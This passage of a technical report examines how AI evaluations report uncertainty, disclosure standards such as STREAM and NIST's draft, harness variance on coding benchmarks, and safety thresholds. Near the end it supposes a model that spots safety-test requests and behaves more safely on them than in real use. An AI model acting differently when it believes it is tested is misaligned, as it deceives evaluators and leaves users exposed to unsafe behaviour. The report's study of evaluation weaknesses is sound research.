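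The EU code has the closest link to law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act binds them either way. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, quote Article 55 of the act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them against "standardised protocols". The code's appendix requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the fraud disclosure, the grader check is evidence of internal validity (the score reflects what the model did, not a flaw in the method). The target quantity and the system prompt bear on external validity (the result carries over to real use), and the settings, code and files let others reproduce the result. The three requirements are broad, so a company that signs the code would still need something like STREAM to know what to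 write.

None of the three voluntary standards quite fits the fraud test. STREAM covers chemistry and biology, although McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be easy to extend to other fields. The NIST draft focuses on capabilities but notes that many of its practices apply to other kinds of behavior. NAAIMES explicitly excludes refusal tests and tests of how a model tends to behave. Evaluators who measure safe behavior therefore have to adapt standards written mainly to measure capabilities.

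For uncertainty, STREAM also requires an interval and the number of runs for full credit, but not a statement of what the interval covers. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, a model averages 47.3% over 10 runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another sample passage gives the standard deviation as 8.2 points. Dividing that by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives ± 5.1 points, which almost matches the printed interval, so the interval seems to cover only variation between reruns. A third passage describes a test with 48 questions, few enough that an interval that allowed for new questions could be as wide as ± 14 points. A report could therefore get full credit for an interval that is much too narrow for the claim it makes. Adding a sentence on what the interval covers would fix this.

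STREAM is stronger on thresholds. It requires developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. In the sample text, a developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. If the developer changed that threshold after seeing a score of 63%, it would have to disclose the change.

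### How much evaluators disclose

Most published evaluations report far less than these lists include. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested named language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding and other fields. They had a language model check 4,766 full texts for six settings: prompting strategy, reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffolding and the use of several agents. Of the 3,052 papers for which they could tell which settings applied, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied. The rate was 3.0% for papers from 2026.

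This all-or-nothing measure is harsh because a paper fails with a single omission. About 72% of papers described their prompting strategy. Only 21% of those testing a reasoning model disclosed whether reasoning was on, and under 6% of those testing a model that could use tools disclosed whether it had any. Many of the researchers who left out tool use probably used no tools and didn't think to mention it, but a later reader can't tell. Only 18% of papers gave the date of the test, which matters because providers can change the model behind a name without notice.

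*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) started from two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for supposedly the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't decide which score to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

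They then scored the papers that introduced 12 well-known benchmarks. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it identified the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the four older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the model or identified the exact test environment by a hash of its contents. Some gave a version label, but a maintainer can later attach the same label to a different environment.

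The comparison is a little unfair to the agent papers, because the older benchmarks had no harness to describe and some got credit on cost for reporting the cost of training. On the other three fields, agent benchmarks average 0.48 and the older ones 0.71, though the agent papers did slightly better on model settings. One person did all the scoring, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect a second scorer might change two or three scores. The audit covers only the original papers, so it provides little evidence about how later teams report results on these benchmarks.

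Uncertainty isn't one of the five fields in this audit, so a paper could get a perfect score without reporting an error bar. *Ask Which, Not How Good* partly fills that gap with an audit of preprints from 2024 to 2026. Among those that used a judge model to compare systems, about 46% reported some measure of uncertainty and about 20% reported repeating the measurement. As in the other audit, a language model read the papers, and its answers agreed with hand checks about 88% of the time.

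Developers' own reports seem to disclose less than academic papers. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports scores for 38 documents on what they disclose about whether models had already seen the test items. System cards disclosed the least and benchmark papers the most. Scorers disagreed mainly about whether a disclosure was full or only partial, which was also the hardest decision for Moghadasi and Ghaderi. A standard that spells out what earns full credit, as STREAM does, should help.

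OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes some of the listed items, such as 95% intervals and the source of its fixed jailbreak prompts, but it leaves out what the intervals cover. The GPT-5 card was more useful there because it explained how OpenAI calculated the intervals.

Even a cooperative developer can disclose too little for outsiders to reproduce its safety claims, as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a research center at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most open arrangement they could observe, but Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk report and relied largely on internal methods. The general trend is also discouraging, with the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index,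 which scores AI companies out of 100, falling from 58 to 40 between the last two editions.

### Leaked items, hazards and trade secrets

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details. If they publish the test items, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will mean less. NAAIMES advises keeping questions or answers private where contamination is a risk. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, also accepts withholding details that would undermine a test's validity.

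This justifies hiding the items, but not the results. The fraud team's file of IDs, types and verdicts contains almost nothing a developer could train on, and it supports every calculation of sampling error in this report. Without the items, though, readers cannot judge whether the requests are realistic and the grades are right. Publishing a few examples helps if the team explains how typical they are, which STREAM requires for full credit. A neutral body could also hold the items and run the tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST planned to begin voluntary testing on hidden data in the summer of 2026. It warned against reading too much into early results because the program would start with few datasets.

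Hazardous detail is a more serious problem. A full account of a bioweapons test might include a working protocol, and one of how testers got past a model's safeguards could show readers how to do the same. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out such details without losing points if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. Evaluators can also redact part of an example. One sample text blacks out the pathogen and the steps but keeps the question's structure and its difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

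The statistical part of a disclosure is rarely hazardous. Knowing the number of items and trials, the agreement between graders or the width of the interval wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. A developer that withholds these figures along with its protocols can't justify doing so by citing the hazard.

Commercial secrecy affects more of the disclosure. A company may not want competitors to see its harness, its prompts or the way it fine-tuned a model for a test. McCaslin and colleagues consulted AI companies and tried not to require disclosure of proprietary methods. They suggest a statement from an outside party here too, when only sensitive details could show how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

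The value of such a statement depends on who makes it and what they checked. "An independent institute reviewed our methods" could mean that someone read a summary or regraded 100 answers. In the fraud disclosure, the institute confirms the counts but doesn't vouch for the rubric.

### Three levels of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, to make rules of this kind compulsory for papers that claim an advanced model is safe enough. A score on its own would not trigger the rules. They would apply once the authors use the score to argue that a model is fit for release, that it falls below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. Any paper that reports tests of certain dangerous capabilities would also count, whatever it concludes. Authors would list each safety claim and assign it to one of three levels:

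| Level | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no serious risk | Prompts, code, rubrics, data and model version, enough to rerun the test | Anything the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Everything to reviewers; a summary and reasons for redactions to the public | Strong claims, with qualifications |
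| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

Under the restricted level, authors could still mention a result, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. It avoids disputes over whether secrecy is justified, because authors may withhold information as long as they don't draw those conclusions.

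The proposal would start with five questions on the form that authors already fill in. One is whether every numerical safety claim has a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty. This would help, but authors could truthfully answer yes with an interval that covers only variation between reruns. The required scope statement is better because authors must describe which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with what grading, and list the uncertainties that remain, such as the judge's error rate. An invented example in the proposal states that nobody has estimated that error rate, so readers know what to ask about next.

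In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff of government AI institutes would review confidential material. Members would serve three-year terms and step aside from any paper whose authors they had worked with in the past five years. These rules address the fair objection that the few people qualified to review such work often have ties to the companies. They also limit the supply of reviewers, and the trial would handle at most five papers a year. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how openly readers can check their claims. Authors who claimed the controlled level in bad faith would have their papers rejected.

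Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies wouldn't simply publish elsewhere, because they submit their best technical work to NeurIPS for the credibility that peer review gives it and a company report lacks. That may hold for research papers, but developers announce most release decisions in system cards, which no conference reviews, so the proposal would miss many of the claims that matter most. STREAM was written for system cards, but companies can ignore it. Of the rules discussed here, only the EU's have legal force.

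### Time and length

Developers often write system cards in a hurry, and a card may cover dozens of tests. A page on each test would make an already long document longer, and critics may reasonably doubt that anyone would read it all.

McCaslin and colleagues answer that most of their criteria take a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template. If several tests share the same settings, a developer can describe them once. If an outside group built the test, that group can fill in the parts it knows best. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors would need only minutes to confirm that the rules don't apply to their paper, and that the rest might need several hours, which is little compared with the weeks that testers spend on a major evaluation.

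Software can fill in much of the page. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the 12 papers, only omissions, and concluded that automatic recording would help more than stricter peer review. They wrote additions of about 30 lines each for two open-source harnesses. After each run, the harness saves a file with the model, settings, cost and failures. A second script checks that the file is complete but not that the entries make sense, so it would accept a temperature of 999.

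No harness can record why the team dropped 20 requests or which rubrics the team rejected, so someone has to write that part. NAAIMES leaves open which steps evaluators with little time or money should take first. For uncertainty, sharing the item-level file is probably the best first step, since it takes little work and lets other people do the statistics. Next, evaluators can add a sentence on the target quantity, another on what the interval covers, and the results of checking the judge against human graders.

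## Judging a result whose analysis is only partly disclosed

Few reports come with a page like the one for Heron 3. A reader who has only a score, an item count and perhaps a "±" can still check a good deal:

1. Identify the target. Write down which items, prompts and harnesses the claim covers.
2. Rebuild the smallest standard error that fits the published score and item count.
3. If the report prints an interval, work out which sources of variation it omits.
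4. Add a plausible amount for pipeline variance, and note where that figure comes from.
5. Decide whether the claim survives. If it already fails at step 2, adding more variance can't rescue it.

### Two scores without intervals

Suppose a developer announces that model A is better than model B at fixing software bugs, because A scored 78.0% and B scored 75.5% on the same 500 items. The announcement gives no intervals.

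The claim is about fixing bugs in general, so the target is generalized accuracy. The reader should still ask which population of bugs the developer means. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 items, by weighting its 12 code repositories equally instead of its tasks. Some scores moved by as much as 12 points. The top submission under this weighting scored 78.0%, with an interval from 69.4% to 84.6%. That interval is about twice as wide as the usual formula would give for 500 independent items, probably because 12 repositories are a small sample.

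If the items are independent, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the gap between the scores has an unpaired standard error of 2.7 points. A paired analysis would lower it, but the reader doesn't know the correlation between the models' item scores and has to assume one.

| What the reader allows for | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| New items, no pairing | 2.7 | −2.7 to 7.7 |
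| New items, paired, correlation 0.5 | 1.9 | −1.2 to 6.2 |
| The same, plus a harness standard deviation of 3.5 points for each model | 5.3 | −7.9 to 12.9 |

All three intervals include zero. The last row, √(1.9² + 3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5.3, applies only if the claim extends to other harnesses. The 3.5 comes from a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the 5.3 illustrates the size of the problem and isn't an estimate for this benchmark.

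The developer probably averaged several runs, because 75.5% of 500 is 377.5 items, which no single pass-or-fail run can produce. If so, the usual formula gives the largest sampling error that independent items could produce, and the intervals in the first two rows may be too wide. For a 2.5-point lead to be significant, the error would have to fall below 1.3 points, which without averaging would take a correlation of about 0.77.

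Real data can show whether that is plausible. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neighboring entries in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified. A typical pair disagreed on 61 of the 500 tasks, which implies a paired standard error of √61/500, or 1.6 points. A 2.5-point lead would then be 1.6 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The lead would be significant if A and B disagreed on fewer than about 40 tasks, which can happen. The two leaders, tied at 396 tasks solved, disagree on only 36. So the developer hasn't established A's lead, but the reader can't conclude that the models are equally good either.

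Liu and colleagues tested 29 neighboring pairs and found no significant difference within any of them, or within any pair up to five ranks apart. On a larger SWE-bench set, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs differed significantly.

Presentation can make such gaps look more certain than they are. When Liu and colleagues dropped the tasks that the top twenty all solved or all failed, the spread of the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighboring pair differed significantly. They also sorted the top thirty into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an entry was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. As a result, a score of 78.0% falls in the first tier and 75.5% in the second, although a typical pair with those scores would not differ significantly.

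### What a printed "±" leaves out

In July 2026, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard listed its top entry at 83.8% ± 1.2% and its fourth at 79.3% ± 1.5%, without explaining the "±". Readers can still work out that the top entry's 1.2 points can't include the variation from drawing new tasks, because the number is too small. The benchmark has 89 tasks, with five attempts at each. If every task were equally hard, the standard error for new tasks would be √(0.838 × 0.162/445), or 1.7 points. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the actual standard error must be higher.

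If the 1.2 is a standard error for reruns, the variance within tasks is about 0.064, which leaves 0.072 between tasks. The standard error for new tasks is then √(0.072/89 + 0.064/445), or 3.1 points. The 4.5-point lead over fourth place is 2.3 standard errors if the claim is about these 89 tasks, but only about 1.5 if it is about similar tasks in general (again assuming a correlation of 0.5).

Messing did a fuller version of this check on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on the 89 tasks. The published intervals, which account only for variation between reruns, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. His widest intervals, which also allow for new tasks and other harnesses, separate none. The harness component of these intervals is his 3.5-point estimate, used in the table above.

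Two results can differ significantly, however, even when their confidence intervals overlap. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives the example of overlapping intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, where the difference has a p-value of 0.03. When two scores have the same standard error s, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92s. For significance at the 5% level, an unpaired test needs a gap of only 2.77s, and a paired test at correlation 0.5 needs 1.96s. In the 500-item example, the separate intervals would overlap up to a gap of 7.4 points, while the paired test could establish a lead of 3.7 points.

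The "none of 16" result doesn't by itself mean that all the gaps are noise. Messing also calculated an interval for each gap, which is the better test. If each model has a harness standard deviation of 3.5 points, harness variance alone could explain a gap of up to 9.7 points, and adjacent models on a leaderboard are rarely that far apart.

Models further apart on a leaderboard are easier to distinguish. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, compared 26 agents on public Terminal-Bench 2.0 results, accounting for how results might vary with new tasks but not with other harnesses. It found a significant difference in only 1 of 25 neighboring pairs, but in 77% of all 325 pairs. The post calls the other 23% "statistically equivalent", which is too strong because a test with 89 tasks can easily miss a real difference.

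### How far the harness figure carries over

These reanalyses were possible because Terminal-Bench publishes the result of every trial. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) also used those results, and estimated from 62,682 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that the model accounted for 88% of the variance in agents' ability, the harness for 8% and the particular combination of the two for 4%. *How good is your harness?* seems to contradict this, finding on the same benchmark that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model.

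The variance shares depend on which models are in the data. Bulut's 55 models ranged from weak to strong, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 in log-odds, compared with 0.5 for harnesses. Two adjacent models near the top of a leaderboard differ far less than two models picked at random, so a harness effect that is small relative to the whole range can still reverse their order.

The 3.5 points could be too high or too low for another benchmark. Where models and harnesses overlapped enough to separate their effects, Bulut's standard deviation for the model-harness combination was 0.56 in log-odds on SWE-bench Verified and about 0.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro and found differences of 0 to 8 points. The time limit can also affect the difference between harnesses. On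 Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between two harnesses for GPT-5.4, and most of it disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long.

Instead of borrowing a figure, a reader can calculate how much harness variation would overturn the claim. For a gap d with standard error s, the lead stops being significant when each model's harness standard deviation exceeds

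√( ((d/1.96)² − s²)/2 ).

A harness standard deviation of 1.7 points is enough to make a 6-point lead inconclusive, even when the paired standard error is 1.9 points and the lead is more than three times that. Given the differences above, a reader should doubt the lead unless both models used the same harness and the developer limits the claim to that harness.

Anthropic recommends skepticism about leads of under 3 points on agent tests until the setups are documented and matched. In its experiments, one model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no resource limits than with the strictest ones.

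If the trial-level file is public, the reader should first check that it reproduces the published score. Of the 41 SWE-bench runs that Bulut could check this way, two had files that did not match their scores. One had a published score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Including those two runs would have made the estimated variance of the model-harness combination more than five times as large.

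### A safety threshold

Release decisions depend less on comparisons between models than on comparisons with a fixed limit. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most companies' policies describe dangerous levels of capability for comparison with evaluation results.

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards if a model can complete 20% or more of a certain kind of hazardous task. The developer reports 30 successes in 200 tasks, or 15%, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. That conclusion is wrong only if the true rate is 20% or higher, so a one-sided bound is appropriate. The one-sided 95% upper bound, by the Wilson method, is 19.6%, so the claim holds only narrowly after accounting for sampling error.

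The result holds under few other assumptions. Adding a harness standard deviation of 3.5 points raises the upper bound to about 22%. If the 200 tasks are instead 10 versions of each of 20 scenarios, and scores within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the upper bound is about 23% without including harness variation.

Treating harness variation as symmetric also unduly favors the developer. A clumsy harness or a short time limit can only make the model look less capable than it is, and the policy is presumably about what a determined user could get the model to do. In Buchanan and colleagues' runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed trials ended because time ran out. If the same was true of the hazardous tasks, the 15% would partly reflect the time limit. The upper bound therefore applies to the success rate in that setup, not to the model's capability. *What AI evaluations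 for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to put an upper bound on capabilities as a fundamental limit of current evaluations.

The effect of a small test depends on how the policy is worded. If safeguards apply only once the developer has shown that the model's success rate is above 20%, a small test makes release easier. A model that succeeds at 3 of 10 tasks scores 30%, but the exact one-sided lower bound is 8.7%, so the safeguards wouldn't apply. If safeguards apply unless the developer has shown that the rate is below 20%, even 0 successes in 10 isn't enough to avoid them, because the upper bound is 26%. For dangerous capabilities, the second rule seems clearly better.

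The rule causes false alarms. A model with a true rate of 15% would fail the 200-task test about 45% of the time. With 800 independent tasks, it would fail about 2% of the time, so a developer that considers the rule too strict can run a larger test.

### What no interval can show

An interval can't show whether the test measures the right thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that capabilities are only an indirect proxy for risk. Even a sensible task can have a faulty grader. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, the pass rates of five tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mainly because the old graders had been rejecting valid solutions. If a grader always rejects a valid solution, the failures are consistent across reruns, which narrows an interval computed only from those reruns.

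Contamination can have the same effect, since a model that has memorized an answer will tend to give it every time. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that saw only a bug's description named the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on unfamiliar repositories. Some of that gap could come from differences in difficulty. Liu and colleagues found no clear sign that the leading agents did better on older tasks, but they note that age is only a rough proxy for exposure.

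A confidence interval also doesn't account for a model behaving differently when tested. For example, a model might recognize 60% of the requests in a safety test as test requests and answer 98% of those safely, but answer only 70% of the others safely. It would score 86.8%, with a 95% interval of 83.5% to 90.1% on 400 requests. If the model mistakes only 5% of real requests for test requests, its safe rate in use is 71.4%, and adding more test requests would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to that rate.

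Leaving out an interval hides the sampling error, and a bare "15%" looks more certain than "15%, upper bound 19.6%". Some critics may still conclude that error bars give false assurance, because they make a number look scientific while omitting the errors that could matter most. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people read statistics, gives this concern some support, reporting that many readers overstate how certain an interval is to contain the true value. But it also found that readers who see intervals make fewer definitive statements about whether an effect exists and more often discuss how large it might be.

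Intervals are more useful for rejecting claims than for confirming them. Readers can set aside a 2.5-point lead that is within the sampling error without investigating contamination, but contamination or a faulty grader could still explain a lead well outside it. Developers can make false assurance less likely by printing the assumptions next to the number. For the hazardous tasks, "at most 19.6%" would mislead. Critics would know what to check if the developer instead reported "at most 19.6% with this harness and time limit, if these 200 tasks are independent and represent the threat."
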